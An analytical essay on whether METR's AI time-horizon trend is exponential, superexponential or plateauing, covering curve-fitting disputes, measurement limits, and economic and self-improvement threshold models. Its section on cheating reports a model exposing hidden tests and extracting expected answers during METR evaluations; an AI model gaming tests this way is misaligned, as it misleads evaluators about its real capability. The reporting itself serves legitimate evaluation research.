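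The logarithmic scale is the better default for this series because METR's errors are proportional to the time horizon being estimated. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. An error of 50 minutes would be small for Claude Opus 4.5, but it is about seven times the upper bound for GPT-4.

Ge and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on the scale. They model AI capability as a product of two logistic curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning, the step-by-step problem solving that companies began training into models in 2024. They prove that a product of staggered logistics grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection and then levels off. In their fit, the base model's inflection came in November 2024 and reasoning's was due in June 2026. The fitted curve stays close to METR's exponential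 until about July 2026 and then flattens.

This is the stronger case for a plateau. A series of S-curves can look exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving, so a good exponential fit doesn't guarantee that another will come. But the plateau then depends entirely on no third technology appearing, and Ge and colleagues say that whether one will appear is a question for people who know the field.

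### Four shapes that fit equally well

The forum analysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, which uses the 2026 version of METR's tasks, avoids the problem of mismatched scales by putting every curve into one statistical model. The model gives each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between them. METR treats all tasks that take people the same time as equally hard, but this model lets their difficulty vary.

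The author then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that the horizon grows exponentially. All four shapes fitted about equally well, and their scores for predicting left-out data differed by at most about six points, but their forecasts were years apart. The author associates the 125-year threshold below with the AI Futures Project's forecast of an automated coder.

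| Shape of ability over time | Date of a one-month horizon (95% interval) | Date of a 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
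| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The author also fitted a curve with a singularity. The data hardly changed the prior range of singularity dates, so the likelihood ratio between any two dates was close to 1. Any singularity date estimated from these data therefore mainly reflects the starting assumption.

The power law can describe growth faster or slower than exponential, and the fit ruled out slower growth. The data showed no sign of a gradual slowdown, but a plateau could still lie ahead, since the saturating curve fitted as well as the others.

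A METR researcher replied that adding the older models, back to GPT-2, would probably improve the fit of a straight line or a power law that bends slightly upwards. When the author added them, the scores moved even closer together, to within about three points, and a visible kink appeared that no single smooth curve fit well.

The same exchange shows that much less is known about horizons at 80% success. METR's figure for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5 was 42 minutes. The forum analysis gave about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but about 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got about twice METR's figures for the leading systems. He suspected that the gap came from tasks whose human completion times are only estimates. The forum analysis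 found that switching between its two definitions moved the forecast dates by roughly a year or less, because using random tasks lowers the whole curve without changing its shape.

### The superexponential assumption in AI 2027

One of the models behind *AI 2027* extended METR's trend to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. It put 45% weight on superexponential growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized this choice in June 2025, and AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* sets out the argument.

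titotal's sharpest point follows from the formula for the sum of the doublings. The singularity arrives after T ÷ (1 − r) months whatever the starting horizon is. With the project's median first doubling of 4.5 months, and leaving aside any speedup from AI research, that is 45 months from the start, whether today's AI can manage 15 minutes of work or 15 nanoseconds. titotal also found that the curve fitted the past badly when run backwards.

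The AI Futures Project replied that the ease of each doubling should depend on how capable the AI already is. Someone who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the starting doubling time, which shifts the curve to the right. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond objection, but the forecast still depends on T and r, which are hard to estimate from the series. Lifland's intuitions from his own coding experience about the difficulty of different doublings implied an r of about 0.93 for the step from hours to weeks and 0.7 for the step from weeks to years. With a four-month first doubling, the singularity would be 57 months away using the first value and 13 months away using the second. The project chose a median of 0.92 for its next model, which gives 50 months.

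METR made the same criticism of that newer model in a January 2026 note. Changing this one parameter can move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The poor fit to the past came largely from a bug in how the code calculated the speedup from AI research. Fixing it moved the median date by about nine months. All the corrections together, including some from another critic, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

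The project did not give up superexponential growth, and concluded that 45% had been too low a probability for it. But it bases that judgment on conceptual arguments about long tasks, and considers the apparent upward bend in the data little evidence by comparison. The two sides therefore agree on more than their tone suggests. titotal had fitted two three-parameter curves to the same points, and by 2030 one reached an infinite task length while the other reached a few months. The project replied that it liked that part of the critique.

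titotal also found that a popular graph of the *AI 2027* forecast, on which people were plotting each new model, did not come from the simulations at all. Lifland agreed that it was not representative. A new model that landed on that line therefore said nothing about the forecast.

### Testing the forecasts on later models

A fairer test compares each curve with models that were not used to fit it. Ge and colleagues don't give the ceiling of their logistic curve, but it is twice the horizon at the inflection point. On METR's old tasks, OpenAI's o3 scored 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 109 in July, so the curve passes through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, which puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

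Claude Opus 4.5 came out days after the last model in the paper's data. METR estimated its time horizon at 289 minutes on the old tasks, well above the curve's ceiling, and published the figure seven weeks before the paper's date. But the confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone could not refute the curve.

*Time Horizon 1.1* later expanded METR's task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the horizon estimates for GPT-5 by 55% and Opus 4.5 by 11%. Applying the larger increase to the logistic curve's ceiling, which is generous to that curve, raises it to a little over five hours.

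The next table starts from METR's corrected figure of 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 on the new tasks and extends it using the doubling times that METR published in January 2026. The last row gives the measured values, as tabulated by Metavert.

| Forecast in hours | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic ceiling, raised for the new tasks | about 5 | about 5 |
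| Doubling every 196 days (trend since 2019) | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Doubling every 131 days (trend since 2023) | 7.2 | 10 |
| First doubling 131 days, each later one 10% shorter | 7.1 | 10 |
| Doubling every 89 days (trend since 2024) | 8.7 | 14 |
| METR's measurement (95% interval) | 12.0 (5.3 to 60.6) | 17.4 (8.5 to 55.1) |

The logistic curve has failed because Mythos Preview's whole interval lies above even the raised ceiling, although METR says only that this model's horizon is at least 16 hours. The trend with a seven-month doubling time also looks doubtful. But the exponential with a steady 131-day doubling time and its superexponential version give the same forecast to within a few percent, so the results from two record-setting models did not help distinguish them.

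Both measurements came in above every forecast, but part of this apparent acceleration is due to selection. Several companies release strong models, METR measures each with a large error, and the model whose score is most overestimated is the most likely to set the record. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also from February 2026, scored 6.4 hours, and GPT-5.4 scored 5.7 in March.

None of this counts against the two-part model of Ge and colleagues, which stays close to the exponential until July 2026. A refitted logistic could also still fit, with a later inflection and a higher ceiling. S-curves are irritating in this way, because each failed forecast can be replaced by one with a later slowdown, which may eventually prove right.

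### The bend in 2024

Most disputes about superexponential growth are about a kink in the series around 2024. METR's doubling time is 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. On a log scale, an analyst can describe this as a curve that bends steadily upwards, or as two straight lines that meet at a corner, in which case the growth rate is no longer rising.

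A forecast depends heavily on the start date of the fitted series. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, and METR counts a month of work as 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it reaches a month in February 2028. If it doubles every 89 days, it reaches a month in January 2027. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the dates are January 2030 and November 2027.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes the kink as a change from about threefold growth a year to about tenfold. It links the faster rate to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of the computing budget, which would make the faster growth a one-off.

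Some of the bend in the curve may come from the scale used to measure difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so steady improvement would have looked unusually fast during that period.

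This can't be the whole explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year later, a doubling about every 97 days. All of that growth came beyond the flat stretch.

The change of tasks also steepened the line, because the new suite lowered the scores of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those of recent models. This shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

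### What limits the measurements

In the curve that METR fits to a model's results, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit has two parameters: h, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In a March 2026 post on modelling assumptions, METR said its code had mistakenly penalised steep curves. The penalty flattened every curve, and a flatter curve for a strong model crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing it lowered the horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0.

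Even without the penalty, better results can lower the estimated horizon. METR's analyst took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the original curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

The analyst also tried other reasonable treatments of the same model.

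| Treatment of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 hours |
| Successes on all tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

At a doubling time of 129 days, the gap between the first and last rows equals about five months of progress. The analyst warns against anchoring on the noise-adjusted numbers, which come from adding extra noise to the data and extrapolating backwards. All five values are still inside METR's published interval, but readers usually quote the middle number instead of the interval.

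Most of this uncertainty comes from a shortage of long tasks. The suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31, and the rest have estimated times. The analyst found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out a similar shortage in 2025, when the estimates in the range of one to four hours rested on just 14 tasks. By February 2026 METR described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

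A constant error in the human times would matter little, because it would shift every point by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The horizons moved by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

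An error that grows with task length is more serious because it bends the curve. In its January note, METR credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with observing that most of the longest tasks have no recorded human completion times. If METR overestimates the length of these tasks, the acceleration in 2025 may be partly an illusion. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a similar bias that the public data can't confirm or rule out.

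### When the model cheats

In June 2026 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard software. The model sometimes slipped code into its trial submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40). Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), because it removed the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

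Extending the 129-day trend from Opus 4.6 gives about 26 hours for late June. The marking rules lead to different conclusions about the same model. Under the first, progress had stalled since February. Under the second, it was nearly three times ahead of the trend, and under the third it was more than ten times ahead, which would look like the start of a singularity.

Metavert's summary of METR's risk report from May 2026 suggests that cheating is not limited to a single model. Reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Since cheating inflates results on the longest tasks, any that goes undetected adds an upward bend to the curve.

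### New evidence in November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's new assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

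That counts against the plateau that Ge and colleagues' two-part model placed at about July, at least for work that a computer can check. The systems did much worse on open-ended tasks. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks also start a separate series, and until METR has measured several generations of models on them, comparing the new results with the old ones raises the same difficulty as the change of suite in January.

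A second report from METR, published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation of research at Anthropic, may have found another kink. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the best evidence so far of a change in slope.

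The fitted curve depends heavily on which models one counts. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone would also fit a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. That reading becomes unconvincing only when the unreleased models are included, and outsiders cannot test those. An uncertainty interval for a change in slope is also too narrow if analysts chose the date of the change after looking at the scores.

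Evidence from everyday work instead suggests slower growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares *AI 2027* and an extension of METR's trend with data that OpenAI released on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that the AI could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly than either forecast implied. But those months cover about one doubling on METR's trend, so this series is even shorter than the one he criticises.

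### A checklist for the next fitted curve

A reader can check a new curve fitted to METR's data points, or to any short series of AI results, in a few minutes with a spreadsheet.

- Find out whether the analyst minimised errors in raw units or in logarithms, and whether every curve got the same treatment. Refit the rivals on the logarithmic scale if the error bars are proportional. If the winner changes with the scale, the comparison has not picked a winner.
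- Remove the last two or three models, refit, and forecast them. Before looking at the result, check that the rival forecasts differ by more than the error bars. If they differ by 3%, as the exponential and the shrinking doubling time do after six months, a success proves nothing about the shape.
- Move the starting date. For METR's series, try 2019, 2023 and 2024 and report all three doubling times. A breakpoint is an extra parameter, and it needs a reason that doesn't come from the graph, such as a new training method.
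- For a Bayesian forecast, compare the range of dates before and after the data. If they match, the forecaster supplied the date. Do the same for any fixed number such as the 10% shrinkage, by trying 8% and 30%.
- Look up the longest tasks in the suite, how many there are, and how many have measured human times. Treat any horizon near that limit as a lower bound. Then check whether the suite changed partway through the series, and how the evaluators marked cheating.

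## Checking whether a smooth trend could hide a threshold

A fitted curve describes the quantity on its vertical axis, which is rarely what people care about. They want to know whether they can hand a whole job to a machine, how fast the economy will grow, or what their own work will be worth. These outcomes depend on measured capability, but seldom in proportion to it. In a threshold model, a smooth change in a cause produces an abrupt change in the outcome once the cause passes a critical value. If AI works like this, measured capability could follow a steady, well-fitted trend right up to an abrupt change in these outcomes.

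Proponents of the gradual view deny that such a break is coming. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is "no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and it helped end a war within days. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to change nothing at first.

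They give two main reasons. The first is slow diffusion, which their whole view depends on. The second is that a system's capability (what it can do on a specified task) differs from its power (how far it can change the world around it). Power depends on what people allow a system to do, so they think nobody can tell on release day whether it will transform anything.

Many people who expect abrupt change could accept that no exam score marks a turning point. The subtitle's claim is stronger, and it holds up better against some threshold mechanisms than others.

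### Long chains of steps

Suppose a job has 100 steps, every step must succeed, and failures are independent. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Raising the per-step rate by less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, raises the job's success rate to about 90%, so a system that usually failed now usually works.

In the next table, the error rate halves from each row to the next.

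| Error rate per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Longest chain completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 2.5% | 78% | 8% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 88% | 28% | 55 steps |
| 0.63% | 94% | 53% | 111 steps |
| 0.31% | 97% | 73% | 222 steps |
| 0.16% | 98% | 86% | 443 steps |

The last column resembles METR's time horizon and doubles with each row. Over the same rows, success on the 100-step job goes from very unlikely to fairly reliable.

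For a chain of any length, raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires cutting the error rate per step by a factor of about 22, or four and a half halvings. If the error rate halved every four months, that would take a year and a half.

Even while the success rate on the full job is close to zero, anyone who records where each attempt broke down can estimate the error rate and so forecast when the job will work. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. First, a new checking tool that catches and repairs nine errors in ten would raise the system's reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% at once, without any change in the underlying model. Second, failures may not be independent. With a constant error rate, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, which would imply an 80% horizon of a little over an hour and a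 half, but METR's figure for what was probably the same model was 42 minutes. Failures seem to bunch on particular tasks, and a system that always fails one kind of step will fail every job that contains it, however good it gets at the rest.

Easy, frequent checking removes the threshold. Suppose a person checks a 100-step job after every ten steps and has the system redo any bad block. If the system gets 99% of steps right, the job takes about 111 steps on average, and at 99.9% it takes about 101. The system is therefore already useful at 99% and only slightly better at 99.9%. Abrupt change is more likely in work that nobody can check until the end.

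Variety in the length of jobs also spreads the change out, though perhaps less than the gradual view requires. Going from 10-step to 10,000-step jobs takes about ten halvings of the error rate, or a little over three years if each takes four months. For the change to take decades, errors in real workplaces would have to fall much more slowly than errors on tests. Narayanan makes this argument in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He says systems can learn to handle rare cases, but will often have to learn inside real organisations doing real tasks. Each organisation would then cross the threshold on its own date. Cotra asks whether skills learned where data are plentiful might carry over to places where data are scarce. If they did, the error rate would fall everywhere at once and many organisations would cross together.

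The same arithmetic can make a harmless change look like a threshold. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares a machine's reliability with the average time it runs before making a mistake. As reliability approaches 100%, this time goes to infinity, although nothing dramatic has happened to the machine. He considers METR's horizon a measure of the second kind. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the sort of computer task that METR uses, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from experience.

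### Bottlenecks and the last few tasks

If AI does a share f of some work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law. A share of 90% makes the work 10 times as fast, and 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Going from 98% to 99% doubles the speed, as does going from 0% to 50%. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. By this formula, that would have made the whole at most about 1.35 times as fast, even if Claude's share had taken no time.

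The outcome depends on how the remaining work shrinks. If AI takes over another ten percentage points of the work each year, the speed-up is twofold after five years, tenfold after nine, and unlimited in the tenth. If AI instead takes over half of the remaining work each year, the speed doubles annually with no break. These two cases are hard to tell apart on a chart of the share automated until little work remains.

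In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a theory of growth based on the same idea. In their model, machines take over a growing share of the tasks that make up the economy. Tasks that still need people can hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a draft that they label preliminary, work out how much output rises if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily an economy can make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. When σ is below 1, every task is a weak link, and unlimited amounts of the others can't replace it. If the tasks that machines take over account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of:

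(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5, this is exactly the speed-up formula, with the share of costs in place of the share of time. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which gives much smaller gains.

| Share of costs that machines take over | Output multiplied by, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software's share of US output) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (their guess for all cognitive work) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
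| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Infinitely good software would add about 1% to output, and infinitely good machines for all mental work would add less than 20% at σ = 0.3. But for every value of σ in the table, the gain grows without limit as the share nears 100%.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which improves the machines, which leads to more automation. They compare a future in which machines eventually do everything with one in which 3% of tasks always need people, and with a middle case in which the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. When they fit the model to the history of American private business, income per person in the three futures is "indistinguishable for the next 75 years", so income data from that period would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 between a future with a threshold and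 one without. Later, growth explodes in the fully automated economy and falls to the rate at which people themselves improve in the one with permanent human tasks. In a second version, where all machines improve as fast as computers have, the explosion comes before 2060.

Growth figures give poor warning of a threshold. A list of the tasks that still need people, with the reason for each, is more useful, because a technical obstacle may be overcome next year, while a physical delay or a law may last for generations. If an essential task that makes up 5% of the work can never be sped up, the work as a whole can speed up at most 20-fold. Solid evidence of such a task would be the best evidence that no explosion is coming.

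*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between economists and AI company heads to how strongly each group thinks weak links limit growth. Narayanan and Kapoor side with the economists. They write that the weakest sector will hold back long-term growth, and that producing new findings isn't even the bottleneck in science. Weak-link models support them for the near future. But in those models most of the gain comes at the very end, so a long record of slow growth can't show that growth will stay slow. To argue that it will, they need some links that never give way. Their example is that society will not let AI run large medical experiments on people, so AI cannot fully replace a medical researcher. This is persuasive for the whole economy, but less so for the research inside one AI company, which has fewer kinds of task and needs permission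 from far fewer people.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link can be enough to cause great damage. His example is a criminal using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that capability is not the same as power and that people design the environment in which AI works. But an attacker chooses an environment that suits the attack, so a capability threshold is more plausible for this kind of harm.

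### Wages and the hardest tasks

A threshold can also lie in the labour market, where the warning signs may be misleading. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, split all work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, which they define as the amount of computing a machine needs to do each one. The frontier of automation moves up this ranking over time. Both machines and people can do the tasks below it, but only people can do those above it.

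Let Φ be the share of tasks below the frontier and K the amount of capital (machines, buildings and computers) per worker. With σ = 0.5 and overall productivity set to 1, their equations reduce to:

output per worker = 1 ÷ (Φ² ÷ K + (1 − Φ)²)

wage = (output per worker × (1 − Φ))²

The next table uses their example of an economy with K = 10 and shows wages as multiples of the wage before any automation. The last column applies their general formula at σ = 0.2, where tasks are much harder to substitute for one another.

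| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage, σ = 0.5 | Wage, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| 85% | 2.5 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 91% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation at first helps workers in this model. As abundant machines take over tasks, output rises and the work that only people can do becomes more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. Beyond a threshold of K ÷ (1 + K), where K is capital per worker, a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. Here K is 10, so the threshold comes when machines can do about 91% of tasks. The threshold doesn't depend on σ, but σ determines how suddenly wages fall. At σ = 0.2, wages are still rising when machines can do 80% of tasks, then lose about 85% of their peak value over roughly the next ten percentage points.

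Capital per worker doesn't stay at 10. Investment in more machines makes labour scarce again, so wages depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. The outcome then depends largely on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. One reason to think it does, given by Korinek and Suh, is that the brain's computing capacity is finite. If there is a limit, the automation frontier reaches the most complex tasks on some definite date, and wages collapse however much people save.

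If human tasks never run out, wages depend on how fast machines take them over. Korinek and Suh illustrate this with machines automating a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks each year. At a rate of 1%, long-run wage growth is 2% a year, and at 5% it is 10%. Above 9%, faster automation lowers wage growth, which is only 6% at a rate of 15%. Above 18%, investment can't keep up and wages collapse, even though people still have tasks left to do.

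In one simulation, automation reaches every task within 20 years, and wages rise slightly before collapsing. In another, it reaches every task within 5 years, and wages collapse after about three. In a third, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of hard tasks, so wages collapse and then recover from about the ninth year as capital accumulates. The direction of wages therefore doesn't prove whether all work can eventually be automated.

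Labour's share of national income is a better early sign than wages, but it can also fall late. At σ = 0.5, the share is 91% when machines can do half of all tasks and 38% when they can do four fifths, which gives plenty of notice. At σ = 0.2, it is still 91% at four fifths, then falls to about 14% at nine tenths. The return on capital is also worth watching because it rises throughout the approach to the threshold.

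Evidence against a threshold would be a large body of work that people keep for themselves whatever machines can do. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would let wages keep growing even when full automation is technically possible. An endless supply of hard tasks may not be enough to keep wages growing. When they add to this scenario a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals, which earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity after 25.

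The gradual view's standard answer to fears of mass joblessness is that as AI makes some tasks cheap, people move to others. Korinek and Suh's model already includes this movement, which is why wages rise at first. Moving to other tasks stops protecting workers once too few tasks remain for too many people. Korinek and Suh also doubt that new occupations will help, because a new job such as writing instructions for AI mostly recombines old elementary tasks.

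A stronger reply is that firms adopt technology slowly, whereas the model assumes they use a machine as soon as it can do a task. If slow adoption cut the effective rate of automation from 20% to 10% of the remaining tasks a year, the economy with endless tasks would have long-run wage growth of 16% instead of a collapse. If task complexity has a ceiling, slow adoption only postpones the collapse.

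### Feedback and the border at r = 1

The abrupt view rests mainly on a different mechanism, the self-improvement loop through AI research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, credit Aghion and his co-authors with a simple version in which one parameter decides everything. In Ord's notation, it is:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the growth model dA/dt = kA^r, A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, k is a constant, and r is the strength of the feedback. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and growth eventually falls behind any exponential. When r is above 1, capability in the model reaches infinity in finite time. Each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, so shrinking doubling times like those in *AI 2027* correspond to an r above 1. If each doubling is 10% shorter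 than the last, r is about 1.15.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings completed | Years needed, r = 0.9 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 41.8 | 20 | 11.2 |
| Infinitely many | never | never | 14.9 |

After three years, capability has risen 7.0-fold, 8-fold and 9.4-fold on the three curves. METR's error bars, a factor of two in each direction, are too wide to tell the curves apart, even though one of them goes to infinity twelve years later.

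The threshold matters for forecasts because AI could cross it without any change in the visible trend. Many economists assume that the pace of discovery depends on the number of researchers, raised to a power λ because researchers partly duplicate one another's work, and on a drag β because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed human workforce, the feedback exponent is 1 − β, which is always below 1. If AI systems do the research, better AI amounts to more researchers, and the exponent becomes 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β. A trend from the years when people did the research can help us estimate β, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens when AI does the research.

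Ord argues that this equation makes explosions look too easy because it leaves out growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. One example is double exponential growth, which results if dA/dt is A × log A. That could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers. Ord concedes that this is a narrow possibility in an equation that treats improvement as continuous.

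Ord thinks it becomes the normal case once one counts the time each round of improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. A laboratory has to design, train and test a model before that model can help build the next. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability can't reach infinity however large the gains. Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and capability to keep rising without limit. The total is finite if each round takes half as long as the one before, but not if the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on.

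A minimum generation time would rule out a singularity but would not make progress slow. Suppose each new model doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. With no minimum, infinitely many generations fit into 40 months. A one-month minimum doesn't affect the first seven generations, which take nearly 37 months in total. After that, capability doubles every month, or grows a thousandfold in ten months, until something else limits it. Ord expects roughly this sequence, in which growth speeds up as generation times fall, continues as a faster exponential, and then levels off. He also notes that a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year, even with no change in the shape of the curve.

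The minimum loop time probably differs across parts of AI development. Ord's examples are decades for a new chipmaking technology, months for training methods, and seconds for the software around a model. He thinks the shortest loops cover too little of the process to keep capability rising by themselves.

### Why a measurement near the border settles little

Ord gives several reasons why we can't predict the future by estimating r from recent data. An explosion depends on whether the time needed for every later improvement adds up to a finite total, but measurements cover only the levels of capability that AI has already reached. Feedback may strengthen as AI takes over more of the research, or fade as good ideas run out. He would count a measured r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

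Accelerating growth doesn't prove that a singularity is coming either. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but remain finite at every date.

Estimates of r also depend on the scale. The ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly for years, but a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so the odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. An r estimated from an index of benchmark scores may therefore reflect how the index was built more than how AI is progressing. Whether growth reaches a singularity depends less on the scale, because if a quantity rises without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

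Near the threshold, a small error in measuring the strength of feedback greatly changes the growth forecast. In Jones and Tonetti's middle case, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero, income per person eventually grows by F ÷ (1 − F) percent a year if F is the strength of the feedback and the population grows by 1% a year. That is 9% for an F of 0.90, 19% for 0.95 and 49% for 0.98, and at 1 or above there is no steady rate. Their fit to private business gives an F of 0.95, but economists cannot measure F to within 0.05. Davidson and colleagues point out that output could take many decades to diverge even when feedback is slightly above the threshold.

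There should be some warning before a threshold, however. In Davidson and colleagues' model, without bottlenecks, growth becomes explosive when AI does 13% of the tasks in every sector, but has already doubled at 8%. Ord suggests watching generation times, and says governments might require the leading companies to report them, especially for the main stages of training. If these times stopped falling while AI was doing most of the research, that would be strong evidence against a singularity. Ruling out a dangerous acceleration as well would take more than measurements of recent progress. Generation times would have to level off at a long minimum, perhaps because training runs or chip factories can't go faster.

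Narayanan and Kapoor's denial of a threshold is weakest on recursive self-improvement, as they partly acknowledge. Besides slow diffusion, they point to bottlenecks inside AI research, such as the cost of computing and the need to collect data from people. But they add that they could be wrong, that recursive self-improvement might produce "some discontinuities in impact", and that the world needs early warning systems for it. They object, however, that definitions of AGI don't identify this danger, since a company could have AGI without a self-improvement loop, or the loop without AGI.

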